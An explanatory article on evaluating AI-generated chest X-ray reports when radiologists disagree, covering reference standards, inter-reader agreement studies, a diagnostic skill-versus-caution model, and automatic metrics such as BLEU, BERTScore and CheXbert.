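# Grading AI-written radiology reports when radiologists disagree

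## Radiology reports, reference reports and the problem of grading them

A radiology report records what an X-ray or scan shows and what it probably means for the patient. It is written by a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images. AI systems can now draft these reports in full. Researchers usually grade a draft by comparing it with the report that one radiologist wrote about the same images during ordinary hospital work. This is cheap because hospitals keep their old reports, but it treats one radiologist's reading as the correct answer when radiologists often read the same image differently.

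### What a report contains and who acts on it

Most reports follow roughly the same order. The indication, near the top, gives the patient's symptoms, the relevant history and the question that the ordering doctor wants answered. The findings then describe what the radiologist saw. The impression comes last and interprets the findings, giving a single diagnosis, a short list of possible ones, or advice to do another scan. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) also allows this part to be called "conclusion", "opinion" or "reading", among other names. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, calls for an impression in all but brief reports.

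Radiologists have a good deal of freedom within that order. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compares six professional guidelines, only three of which recommend reporting normal findings. So one radiologist may write five sentences about a healthy chest, while another may write only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality." The doctors who receive the reports also have preferences. The *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital*, conducted at a large South African hospital, found that 78% of clinicians wanted every organ system covered, normal or not, and 90% wanted a diagnosis in the final comment.

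Those clinicians act on the report. The referring doctor decides whether to treat, wait or scan again, and the American College of Radiology holds that this doctor shares the duty to obtain the results and act on them. Doctors do not always do so. England's patient-safety investigator, HSIB (now HSSIB), described a patient whose hospital X-ray report had raised possible lung cancer. A GP ordered a repeat X-ray and a referral only after coming across the report later, while looking through tests from the hospital stay. The patient died about two months after doctors confirmed the cancer.

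### Grading a draft against the archive

Hospitals archive the final report in the patient's record, and researchers use these archived reports to grade AI models. They give a model the images from an old examination, usually with the indication but without the report, and the model writes a candidate report. A program then scores the candidate by comparing it with the archived report, which is called the reference report. Researchers rank models by their average scores over hundreds or thousands of examinations.

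Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, followed this routine with nine openly available chest X-ray models and four public collections of reports. The models wrote only the findings section, as is usual. In September 2026 the public leaderboard ReXrank listed 29 models for findings alone and nine for findings and impression together. Much of the grading therefore leaves out the impression, which most of the surveyed clinicians insisted on having.

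Some teams use human graders as well as automatic scores. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports both for its model, Janus-Pro-CXR. Five radiologists assessed 300 cases without knowing which reports the AI had written. Jeong and colleagues say automatic comparison became common because expert time is scarce.

### From the patient to the page

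Information can be lost at each step between a patient's condition and the reference report. The image captures part of the condition, the radiologist notices part of what the image captures, and the report contains part of what the radiologist noticed. HSSIB's *Missed detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays* centers on the case of a woman named Tracey, in which information was lost this way.

Tracey was 49, had never smoked and had been coughing for five months when her GP sent her for a chest X-ray in May 2019. She had a side-view X-ray in June and a third X-ray the following January. Three different radiologists read them, and none reported a possible cancer. In February 2020 she had a CT scan, which produces cross-sectional images without the overlapping shadows of an X-ray. It showed a probable tumor of about 4 cm in the left lung and small nodules throughout both lungs. Further tests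 confirmed lung cancer.

The first loss was between the patient and the image. A lung specialist who reviewed the scans for the investigators believed that the cancer had already spread by May 2019, and that the secondary growths would have shown on a CT scan but not on an X-ray. If so, nobody could have reported them from the May film. (Even this is in dispute: a reviewer for the company that employed the second and third radiologists thought some small nodules were visible on it.)

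The main tumor was visible in May, but it was behind the shadow of the heart and the first radiologist did not see it. The report described the lungs as clear apart from a minor change at the left base, and suggested a side view because the right edge of the heart was indistinct. An independent reviewer thought that "a large number" of radiologists would have missed the tumor too.

The second radiologist's later statement suggests that he noticed a vague density over the lower spine on the side view and attributed it to overlapping normal structures. But his report did not mention the density and described the lung bases as clear.

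Radiologists call it a perceptual error when they miss a visible abnormality, and a cognitive error when they notice it but misjudge it. In *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Brady (2016) estimates that 60–80% of errors are perceptual and 20–40% are cognitive. He treats bad writing as a separate hazard. A radiologist can notice and understand every abnormality but still write a confusing report, or sign one in which the dictation software has garbled a word.

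Suppose an AI model had read Tracey's May film and drafted a report describing a mass behind the heart and recommending a CT scan. If that draft were graded against the archived report, the mass would count as a false finding because the archived report doesn't support it, while a draft that called the lungs clear would score well.

### Discrepancy, error and reference standard

Comparing two reports can reveal only discrepancies, which are differences in content, regardless of which report is right. An error is a statement or omission that is wrong by some reference standard, meaning whatever a study treats as correct. Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* when reviewing decades of research on human radiology. They also warn that two readers who agree may have made the same mistake.

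Usage varies. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* uses "discrepancy" for a reasonable difference of opinion and "error" only for something potentially harmful that no expert would defend. Brady leans the same way, regarding reports as opinions and many supposed errors as legitimate disagreements between careful doctors. That usage makes sense in a department reviewing its own staff, where the question is partly who is to blame. The neutral sense is more useful for grading AI drafts, because someone has to count the differences before anyone can decide which are mistakes.

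The grade then depends heavily on the choice of reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of rules for publishing studies of medical tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. It reserves the term "gold standard" for one that is free of error, which is seldom available in imaging research. According to *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), researchers typically extract the standard from clinical reports or have one or more radiologists reread the images, taking the majority opinion.

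A draft that described Tracey's lungs as clear in May 2019 would be right, or nearly so, when graded against the archived report, but would contain a serious omission when graded against the later CT scan. The CT scan is not an entirely fair standard for an X-ray reading, since it can reveal disease that the X-ray could not, and nine months of growth separated the two.

A panel might not have settled the matter either. Three reviewers looked back at the side view, already knowing that Tracey had cancer, and they disagreed. The hospital's head of radiology thought the second radiologist should have caught the abnormality, and the independent reviewer called it clearly visible. The reviewer for the radiologist's own company found it "extremely subtle" and recognizable mainly in hindsight.

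The hospital and the lung specialist agreed that a tumor had been missed but disagreed about how much the miss mattered. A clinically significant error is one likely to change a patient's treatment or follow-up, and this one plainly qualifies because reporting the tumor would have led to a CT scan. But the hospital concluded that the delay had caused severe, permanent harm, while the specialist thought it had made little difference to treatment because the cancer had already spread.

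### MIMIC-CXR

Most research on AI-written chest X-ray reports relies on one public collection, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the collection, which comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients. A study is one examination, often a front view and a side view, together with its report. The team collected all chest X-rays taken between 2011 and 2016 of patients who had at least one in the emergency department during those years, so each patient has about 3.5 studies on average.

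Radiologists dictated these reports to voice-recognition software during routine care, not to serve as an answer key. *RTEX*, which presents a system for ranking and describing X-rays, notes that only some reports have extra sections such as "history" or "technique". The reports averaged 145 words in a sample of 2,238 that Johnson and colleagues checked by hand.

The radiologists also had more information than most models get. They could compare the new film with earlier ones and read a short summary of the patient's illness. Jeong and colleagues gave their models only material from the current examination. If a reference report describes a shadow as unchanged since the last film, such a model can match the phrase only by guessing. Many published rankings depend on the official test portion of MIMIC-CXR, which has 3,269 studies before those without a findings section are removed.

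### Measuring agreement: kappa and tau-b

Two statistics come up constantly in this research. Cohen's kappa measures inter-reader agreement, that is, how closely radiologists agree when they judge the same material independently. Raw percentages flatter readers when most films are normal, because two people who nearly always answer "normal" will agree most of the time whatever is on the films. Kappa corrects for that. Suppose two readers check 100 films for pneumonia:

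| | Reader B: pneumonia | Reader B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: pneumonia | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Reader A: none | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 films, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each reader answers "pneumonia" on 20% of films. If they did so at random, both would answer "pneumonia" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of films and both "none" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which makes chance agreement 0.68. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

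kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends on how common the finding is. If the readers had agreed on pneumonia in 40 films and on its absence in 40, and split the other 20 as before, raw agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.60.

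The same gap appears in real data. Duggan and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and found that raw agreement was above 70% even where alpha was only about 0.3. Radiologists can agree more when checking text for mistakes than when reading films. In the study of *RadCLARE*, a program that looks for errors in the wording of reports, two radiologists searching 1,000 reports reached a kappa of 0.77.

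Kendall's tau-b measures how closely two judges agree on the order of the same items. Researchers use it to check whether an automatic score ranks candidate reports as radiologists do. For example, a radiologist might rank four reports A, B, C, D from best to worst, while a program ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six possible pairs, the two judges agree on the order of five and disagree on one, B and C. With no ties, tau-b is the number of pairs they agree on minus the number they disagree on, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

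The "b" refers to a correction for ties, which are common when radiologists count errors and several reports have one or two each. The divisor becomes the square root of the product of two counts, the pairs that the first judge did not tie and the pairs that the second did not tie. If the radiologist had found B and C equally good, five pairs would agree, none would be reversed, and tau-b would be 5 / √(5 × 6), or 0.91. Tau-b measures only order, so a program can get a high tau-b even if it scores a report with a missed tumor only slightly below one with a misspelled word.

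### Why scalable oversight researchers might care

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the underlying problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They propose experiments in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model without expert help, and experts take part only at the end, to judge the result. In one example, borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a group of people with no clinical training tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice.

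That last step, the experts' verdict, is harder to rely on when grading radiology reports. Bowman and colleagues ran their first test on multiple-choice questions, each with a listed answer. A radiology report, by contrast, makes many separate claims, and a grader has to weigh all of them along with any important omissions. The graders are already the experts, and they disagree, sometimes even after the diagnosis is known. One advantage of radiology as a test case is that, for some patients, a later CT scan or biopsy provides evidence that does not depend on anyone's reading of the original film.

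## How often radiologists disagree about the same image

To measure disagreement, researchers have several radiologists read the same images independently. How much the radiologists agree varies widely with the question. They mostly agree about dense pneumonia in a child's lung, but they agree poorly about whether a faint spot is a nodule. When hospitals check their own radiologists' reports, they record very little disagreement of any kind.

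### Blind re-reading of chest X-rays

Rudolph, Fink and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, gave 563 emergency chest X-rays to nine doctors at a Munich hospital. Three were board-certified radiologists, three were radiology residents (doctors still training in the specialty), and three were residents from other specialties who worked in the emergency department. Every doctor rated each side of the chest for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung), pneumonia and suspicious nodules, on a scale from 0 (no suspicion) to 4 (certain).

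The team measured agreement among the nine doctors with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all readers rank the films identically and 0 when their rankings show no agreement. W was about 0.71 for pneumothorax, between 0.53 and 0.65 for pneumonia and effusion, and about 0.40 for nodules. The doctors treated pneumothorax as a yes-or-no question and mostly chose 0 or 4. When they suspected pneumonia, they usually chose 2, "possible". Agreement was lower on the left side for everything except pneumothorax, probably because the heart covers much of the left lung.

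Training affected agreement, but the main difference was between radiologists, including residents, and everyone else. The radiology residents agreed with one another slightly more than the board-certified radiologists did. The emergency residents agreed least, although they spent more than twice as long on the films as the radiology residents. For nodules, the rank correlation between the emergency residents' combined ratings and those of the board-certified radiologists was only 0.30 on the left and 0.36 on the right.

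Rudolph and colleagues also counted the cases in which at least one board-certified radiologist had some suspicion of a finding and a whole group of residents had none. For effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax, the rate was roughly 20–30% for radiology residents and higher for emergency residents, sometimes above 50%. This test is harsh because one radiologist's rating of 1 ("unlikely") was enough to count as a finding the residents might have missed.

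*Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Elemraid, Muller and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to the way researchers grade AI drafts, because it starts from ordinary hospital reports. Local consultants had reported on the X-rays of 169 children with pneumonia who were treated in the north of England. A senior chest radiologist then read the same X-rays without seeing those reports. The team sorted both readings into four categories based on World Health Organization definitions: lobar (a dense white area), patchy, perihilar (around the roots of the lungs) and normal.

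The two readings differed for 37 children, or 22%, which gives a kappa of 0.70. The reviewer agreed with the local consultants on 47 of the 48 films they had reported as dense pneumonia, but on only 22 of the 43 they had called patchy. Of the other 21 patchy films, the reviewer called seven lobar, five perihilar and nine normal. The reviewer also found changes on six of the 46 films originally reported as normal, four of them lobar. Disagreement was more common in children under five (26%) than in older ones (11%).

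Elemraid and colleagues treat the reviewer as the gold standard, so they count those six original reports as false negatives. But the reviewer was just another radiologist, though a specialized one, and the local consultants had the children's clinical details when they wrote their reports. Their disagreement doesn't show who was right. For example, the reviewer accepted all 17 pleural effusions in the original reports and added 20 more. The local consultants may have missed those 20, or the reviewer may have been readier to call a blurred corner of the lung an effusion. Finding out would take an ultrasound scan or some other evidence from outside the X-ray.

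### Radiologists who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement would remain even if one person read every X-ray. In *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score*, van Assen, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2022) asked six chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, to grade 1,208 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 as normal, mild, moderate or severe. The grade depended largely on how much of the worse lung was affected, with less than a quarter counting as mild and more than half as severe.

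All six radiologists chose the same class for 220 films, or 18%. For another 59%, their grades were split between two neighboring classes, and for 22 films one radiologist chose normal and another severe. One of the six graded the whole set again after four months and chose the same class for 833 films, or 69%. Nearly all the changes were by a single class.

The 18% and 69% figures are not directly comparable, because the first requires six people to agree and the second requires only two readings to match. Kendall's tau gives a fairer comparison. It was 0.77 between the two readings by the radiologist who repeated the task, and between 0.67 and 0.78 for pairs of different radiologists. So this radiologist was about as consistent over time as the best-matched pair were with each other. Only one radiologist was tested this way, but if others are similar, a good part of the apparent disagreement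 between radiologists is inconsistency within each of them.

The radiologists disagreed most in the middle of the scale. All six agreed on 106 of the 402 films with a median grade of severe, but on only 13 of the 305 with a median of moderate. Two of the radiologists tended to grade higher than their colleagues, and two tended to grade lower.

Radiologists still disagree when they use a more detailed scale. In *Early chest x-ray severity assessed by the MBrixia score*, Jensen, Marandi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists score 86 COVID-19 X-rays by dividing the lungs into 12 zones and giving each zone 0 to 3 points. Their kappa was 0.48. Jensen and colleagues warn that an AI model trained on such scores may learn the disagreement too.

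### One spine, ten reports

*Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017) describes a 63-year-old woman with low back pain and symptoms from a nerve root on the right side who had MRI scans at ten centers within three weeks. The ten reports contained 49 distinct findings. None appeared in all ten reports, only one appeared in nine, and about a third appeared in a single report. Kappa across all the findings was 0.20.

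This study had a reference standard of a kind, a list of 25 findings. Two spine radiologists from different institutions agreed on the list after separately reading further scans of the woman, taken immediately before and after the series of ten. On average, a center's report omitted 10.9 of the 25 and contained 1.6 false findings.

There are good reasons not to generalize from those numbers, which describe only one patient. Each center took its own images, so differences between scanners may have contributed to the disagreement. The reference standard was itself the opinion of two of the study's authors, who had expected to find marked variability. Becker's Spine Review's *HSS study underscores consequence of diagnostic errors for lumbar spine conditions* reports that Spreemo Health's Quality Research Institute paid for the work, and that Richard Herzog, who led the study, was the institute's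 executive director.

It is also unclear how many of the omissions were oversights. Most spines show some wear by the age of 63, and a busy radiologist may see a slightly bulging disc and decide not to mention it, while a specialist compiling a reference list would include it. The reports had nearly seven omissions for every false finding, which could be because radiologists left out minor findings on purpose or because they didn't look carefully enough.

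### Why hospital peer review finds so much less

Hospitals check their radiologists' work through peer review, and the most widely used scheme in North America is RADPEER. According to the American College of Radiology's *Understanding RADPEER*, a radiologist reading a new scan looks at the patient's earlier images of the same area and scores the previous radiologist's interpretation on a standard scale.

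*Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* reports that reviewers in RADPEER studies typically find discrepancies in fewer than 10% of cases, most of them clinically unimportant. Some programs find far fewer discrepancies. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot of a similar scheme in which reviewers recorded a discrepancy in six of 611 X-ray examinations and in none of 385 mammograms.

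One reason is that the reviewer can see the original report. A blind reader has to form an opinion independently, whereas a peer reviewer only has to decide whether someone else's is acceptable, and a plausible report influences what the reviewer sees. The reviewer may also know the person under review, or work for them. In the pilot, the program told radiologists the result of every review of their work and required them to reassess any case with a discrepancy. A committee examined the more serious discrepancies and presented some of them at meetings. Given these consequences, a reviewer with a mild doubt might well not report it. Reviewers also completed only 76% of the 2,241 assigned reviews, and one of them completed 26%. If they tended to skip the awkward cases, the discrepancy rate would look lower than it was.

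The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports that external reviewers find significant errors in 3–4% of examinations, up to ten times the rate from internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation carries out external reviews, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the figure is close to the 3–5% that Brady estimates for everyday practice.

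Reviewers can be blunt about a report they have seen if correcting it is their job, because they don't have to worry about offending its author. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* compares trainees' provisional reports on 1,250 CT scans with the consultants' final versions. The discrepancy rate was 14%, and 6% of cases had a major discrepancy. Trainees make more mistakes and CT scans offer more to disagree about, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those from peer review among equals.

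Much of the remaining gap comes from what counts as a disagreement. A peer reviewer gives one verdict on a whole report, usually for a routine case with little wrong, whereas Rudolph and colleagues chose films with plenty of disease and asked for eight ratings of each. The COVID-19 study counts a disagreement when one radiologist grades a film as mild and another as moderate, but neither would report the other to a quality committee for that. The measured rate also depends on how many reviewers must agree that something is an error. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), the share of archived reports with a critical error fell from 3.0% to 1.2% when the researchers counted only errors on which reviewers agreed.

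None of these studies changes one condition at a time, so the contribution of each condition is hard to determine. A low rate of disagreement in peer review is reasonable evidence that colleagues find few reports indefensible, but little evidence of whether they would have written the same reports themselves.

### Not seeing, interpreting differently, drawing the line and leaving out

Some disagreements are perceptual, where one radiologist overlooks a shadow, or cognitive, where two radiologists interpret it differently. Radiologists may also agree that a shadow is fluid but disagree about whether there is enough fluid to count as abnormal. Sometimes two radiologists reach the same conclusion but only one of them writes it down.

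Duggan and colleagues tried to find which of these causes was the main one for each finding. Six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals and marked six findings as present or absent. For nodules and pneumothorax, they could also hedge. The form asked about every finding, so no disagreement could come from a radiologist leaving one out. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha for two individual readers.

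| Finding | Agreement (alpha) | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | Overlooking it |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | Where to draw the line |
| Airspace opacity (a whitened area of lung) | 0.44 | What the abnormality is |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | Ambiguous cases, often hard to see |
| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lung) | 0.23 | Where to draw the line |
| Nodule | 0.18 | All of these |

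The radiologists' later discussions support this classification. When one reader had marked a fracture, the others nearly always accepted it once they knew where to look, so they had presumably missed it. Disagreements over edema usually ended with the group deciding against it, and some were never resolved. In one case of suspected heart enlargement, a dissenting reader persuaded the others by measuring the heart's width against the chest's.

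Agreement on pneumothorax was the highest of any finding in Rudolph and colleagues' Munich study but much lower in Duggan and colleagues' study. The two studies used different statistics, and Duggan and colleagues counted a hedged finding as "present". Rudolph and colleagues also included only patients who could stand for their X-ray, and excluded those with tubes or other devices in the chest that might reveal the diagnosis. A single level of agreement for any finding could therefore mislead without a description of the patients it came from.

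The balance between missed findings and misinterpretations also depends on how errors are found. Rosenkrantz and Bansal (2016), in *Diagnostic errors in abdominopelvic CT interpretation*, searched nearly seven years of abdominal CT reports for corrections that radiologists had added later. They found 785 errors, in about 0.5% of the reports, and 84.1% of the errors were findings missing from the original report. But in a study of body MRI scans led by Danielle Kostrubiak of the University of Vermont Medical Center, specialists re-read scans from other hospitals, and most of the errors were misinterpretations (Imaging Technology News, 2020). Perhaps radiologists are quicker to add a missed tumor to an old report than to retract an opinion, while specialists giving a second opinion are asked to interpret the scan afresh.

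Findings that radiologists see but don't mention are harder to study, because they leave no trace in the report. One approach is to compare the report with a separate reading of the image, as *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) did for 500 chest X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public collection. Five radiologists had looked at only the images and voted on whether each of 14 conditions was present. Another radiologist had assessed the same conditions from only the impression section of each report.

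The two sets of labels matched poorly. For the eight most common categories, average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how reports that express uncertainty are treated. The five-person vote was positive for an enlarged heart in 151 studies, and the report label was negative in 101 of them.

A radiologist who reviewed the mismatches found several explanations. Patients in intensive care have frequent X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart in these patients unless something important has changed. In other cases, the enlarged heart was in the findings section but not in the impression. Conversely, in 49 studies edema was in the report but not in the image vote, often because the reporting radiologist had earlier films for comparison and wrote that the edema had "decreased". In those cases, the remaining edema was too faint to identify from a single film.

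Some of the disagreement came from different labeling instructions. The radiologist who labeled the reports was told to mark only the most specific condition and leave broader categories blank, while those labeling the images marked every condition that applied. This probably accounts for many of the 223 mismatches on one broad category, a widened central shadow in the chest. The average kappa therefore understates the agreement between reports and images, but the difference in instructions cannot explain the missing enlarged hearts.

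Jain and colleagues then trained a language model, VisualCheXbert, to predict what an image shows from the wording of its report. Its labels matched the image vote better than the labels of radiologists who read the same reports, by 0.12 to 0.21 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed conditions and false alarms. Findings that radiologists omit can therefore be partly predicted from the wording of their reports. As with Tracey's tumor, a candidate report could lose marks for a correct finding, here because the reference radiologist saw the enlarged heart but thought it too familiar to mention.

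### Skill and caution

A radiologist who diagnoses more pneumonia than colleagues may be better at spotting it, or may just be more afraid of missing it. Studies in which radiologists re-read the same images cannot easily distinguish the two. The economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) distinguished them in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* by looking at what happened to the patients afterwards.

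Chan and colleagues used chest X-rays from emergency departments in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves former members of the US military. These departments generally give each X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so over many cases the radiologists at one site should receive a similar mix of patients. The main sample has about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia around the time of the X-ray, and a miss rate, the share who were not diagnosed then but were diagnosed within the next ten days.

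If the mix of patients is the same for everyone, so is the share who really have pneumonia. Subtracting a radiologist's miss rate from that share gives the cases caught, and subtracting the cases caught from the diagnosis rate gives the false alarms. Suppose three radiologists each read X-rays for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia:

| | Diagnosed | Missed | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
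| Radiologist A | 90 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Radiologist B | 120 | 3 | 47 | 73 |
| Radiologist C | 120 | 15 | 35 | 85 |

B could be just as skilled as A but more cautious. With a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, B catches two more cases but raises 28 more false alarms. Caution cannot explain C's results, because C diagnoses more patients than A and still misses more pneumonias. If C ranked the films by suspicion as well as A does, C's 120 diagnoses would catch at least as many pneumonias as A's 90. So C must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. This conclusion follows from the diagnosis and miss rates alone and doesn't depend on the figure of 50.

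Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also sent more patients home with pneumonia undiagnosed. If radiologists differed only in caution, each extra diagnosis would prevent at most one miss and never cause one, so a line plotting miss rates against diagnosis rates would have a slope between −1 and 0. The line slopes upward instead, which means that skill varies and the less skilled tend to diagnose more.

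Measuring how much it varies takes a model. Each patient has a hidden level of illness, v, which follows a normal distribution, and has pneumonia if v is above some cutoff c. The radiologist sees only a noisy signal of v. Skill, α, is the correlation between the signal and v. Caution, β, is the number of false alarms that the radiologist considers as bad as one miss. A radiologist who wants to keep the total cost down should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1/(1 + β), which means whenever the signal is above

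τ = [c − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(β/(1 + β))] / α

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A higher β lowers the bar τ. Once the researchers have estimated how common pneumonia is, each combination of diagnosis rate and miss rate corresponds to one value of α and one of β, so they can work backwards from a radiologist's record to both.

The estimated average skill was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies that they would diagnose pneumonia once its probability passed about 13%. Caution, measured by this ratio, ranged from 5.60 to 7.91 between the same percentiles. In the model, making all radiologists equally skilled removes 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. Making them equally cautious removes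 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and has no significant effect on misses.

A radiologist's accuracy and their bar for reporting a finding are linked, because a less accurate radiologist who worries about misses is right to set a lower bar. When Chan and colleagues simulated a rule that imposed the same bar on everyone, patients did worse overall. They also found that more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones, so a long report is not good evidence of a careful reading.

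These results depend on patients being assigned to radiologists almost at random. Chan and colleagues checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, and found only small differences between radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia often and those who diagnosed it rarely. At the 44 sites where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, the upward slope was even steeper. The method also relies on patients with missed pneumonia returning to a Veterans facility and getting the right diagnosis there. Those who went elsewhere count as healthy, though the main results held among patients who relied heavily on the Veterans system. The model also allows for pneumonias that develop after the first X-ray.

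The upward slope is more reliable than the exact figures for skill and caution, which depend on further assumptions, including normal distributions and the idea that a single number can describe a radiologist's skill. The labels "skill" and "caution" are also imprecise. A radiologist who looks cautious may be misjudging their own accuracy. And because the emergency doctor and the radiologist make the diagnosis together, a radiologist who reads images well but writes confusing reports could look unskilled.

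The later visits also reveal only missed cases of pneumonia. Once a patient has started antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had pneumonia, so Chan and colleagues could estimate each radiologist's rate of false alarms but could not identify which patients had received one.

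## Scores built from word overlap, disease labels and clinical relations

Most programs that grade a candidate report against a reference report use the two texts but not the X-ray. BLEU and BERTScore compare words. CheXbert reduces each report to a checklist of conditions, and RadGraph F1 compares findings and the links between them. RadCliQ combines the other scores to predict how many errors a radiologist would count. Researchers introduced all five between 2002 and 2023, and the leaderboard ReXrank still used versions of them in 2026.

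### Matching words: BLEU and BERTScore

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, where researchers needed a quick way to compare a program's translation with a human one. The radiology version is usually BLEU-2, which uses single words and pairs of neighboring words. If p₁ is the share of the candidate's words that also appear in the reference, and p₂ is the same share for pairs, then

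BLEU-2 = b × √(p₁ × p₂)

where b is 1 unless the candidate is shorter than the reference. For shorter candidates b falls below 1, because otherwise a model could get full marks by writing a single safe phrase.

Suppose the reference report is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and the candidate is "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.", which puts the fluid on the wrong side. The scoring code described in Rajpurkar Lab's *ReXrank Evaluation Metrics* treats each period as a word, so both reports have eight words. Seven of the candidate's eight words and five of its seven pairs of adjacent words are in the reference, which gives a score of √(7/8 × 5/7), or 0.79.

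BERTScore, from 2019, allows for near matches. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The program pairs each word in the candidate with the most similar word in the reference, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two average similarities. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which share only the word "no" but could still get a high BERTScore. According to the same review, plausible but wrong statements can also score well. "Left" and "right" appear in nearly identical sentences, so their embeddings tend to be similar.

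Papers use the name BERTScore for several different calculations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *RadEval* (2025) that studies have used different language models and settings, and that only some rescale the result. ReXrank uses a general-purpose language model and a rescaled score that can fall below zero. A BERTScore of 0.4 may therefore mean different things in different papers.

### CheXbert's 14 labels

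In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to fill in a checklist of 14 observations from a report's text. Twelve are abnormalities: atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), enlarged heart, consolidation, edema, a widened central shadow, fracture, lung lesion, lung opacity, pleural effusion, other pleural disease, pneumonia and pneumothorax. The other two are support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". The model marks each observation as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it, except that "no finding" can only be positive or blank.

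An older program, the CheXpert labeler, did the same job with handwritten rules. Smit and colleagues first trained CheXbert to copy the older program's labels, then refined it on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled by hand, plus reworded copies made by machine-translating those reports into German and back. CheXbert handles awkward phrasing better. For example, when a report described a heart as slightly larger but still within the normal range, the older program marked it as enlarged and CheXbert did not.

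On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert matched a radiologist's labels with an average F1 of 0.798. The old program reached 0.743, and a second radiologist reached 0.805. CheXbert did best on atelectasis (0.940) and pneumothorax (0.928), and much worse on lung lesion (0.664), the label that would cover a tumor like Tracey's.

To grade a candidate, a program runs CheXbert on both reports and compares the labels. Precision is the share of the candidate's conditions that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's conditions that are also in the candidate. F1 combines them:

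F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scoring by disease labels requires a yes or no for each condition, so someone has to decide how to count "uncertain". The choice matters most for pneumonia, which radiologists rarely diagnose outright from an X-ray. Smit and colleagues list the labels that an older program assigned to 190,460 reports from Stanford's CheXpert collection. The program marked pneumonia as positive in 4,647 reports and uncertain in 15,907, so counting the uncertain cases as present more than quadruples the number of pneumonias.

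According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, researchers usually publish F1 over all 14 observations (F1-14) or over five common ones (F1-5): atelectasis, enlarged heart, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. Under F1-5, missing a pneumothorax, fracture or lung mass does not lower a model's score.

There are also two ways to average F1 across conditions. Suppose a set of reports has 100 effusions and five fractures. A model finds 80 of the effusions, reports 20 that aren't there and misses all the fractures. Its F1 is 0.80 for effusion and 0 for fracture. The macro average gives each condition equal weight, so it is 0.40. The micro average pools all the decisions before calculating F1, and comes to 0.78 because effusions are more common.

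The checklist doesn't record side, size or position, however the scores are averaged. The candidate report that puts the effusion on the wrong side gets the same labels as the reference, positive for effusion and negative for pneumothorax, so it gets a perfect score. A 4 mm nodule and a 4 cm mass are both labeled "lung lesion". Air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel, has no label.

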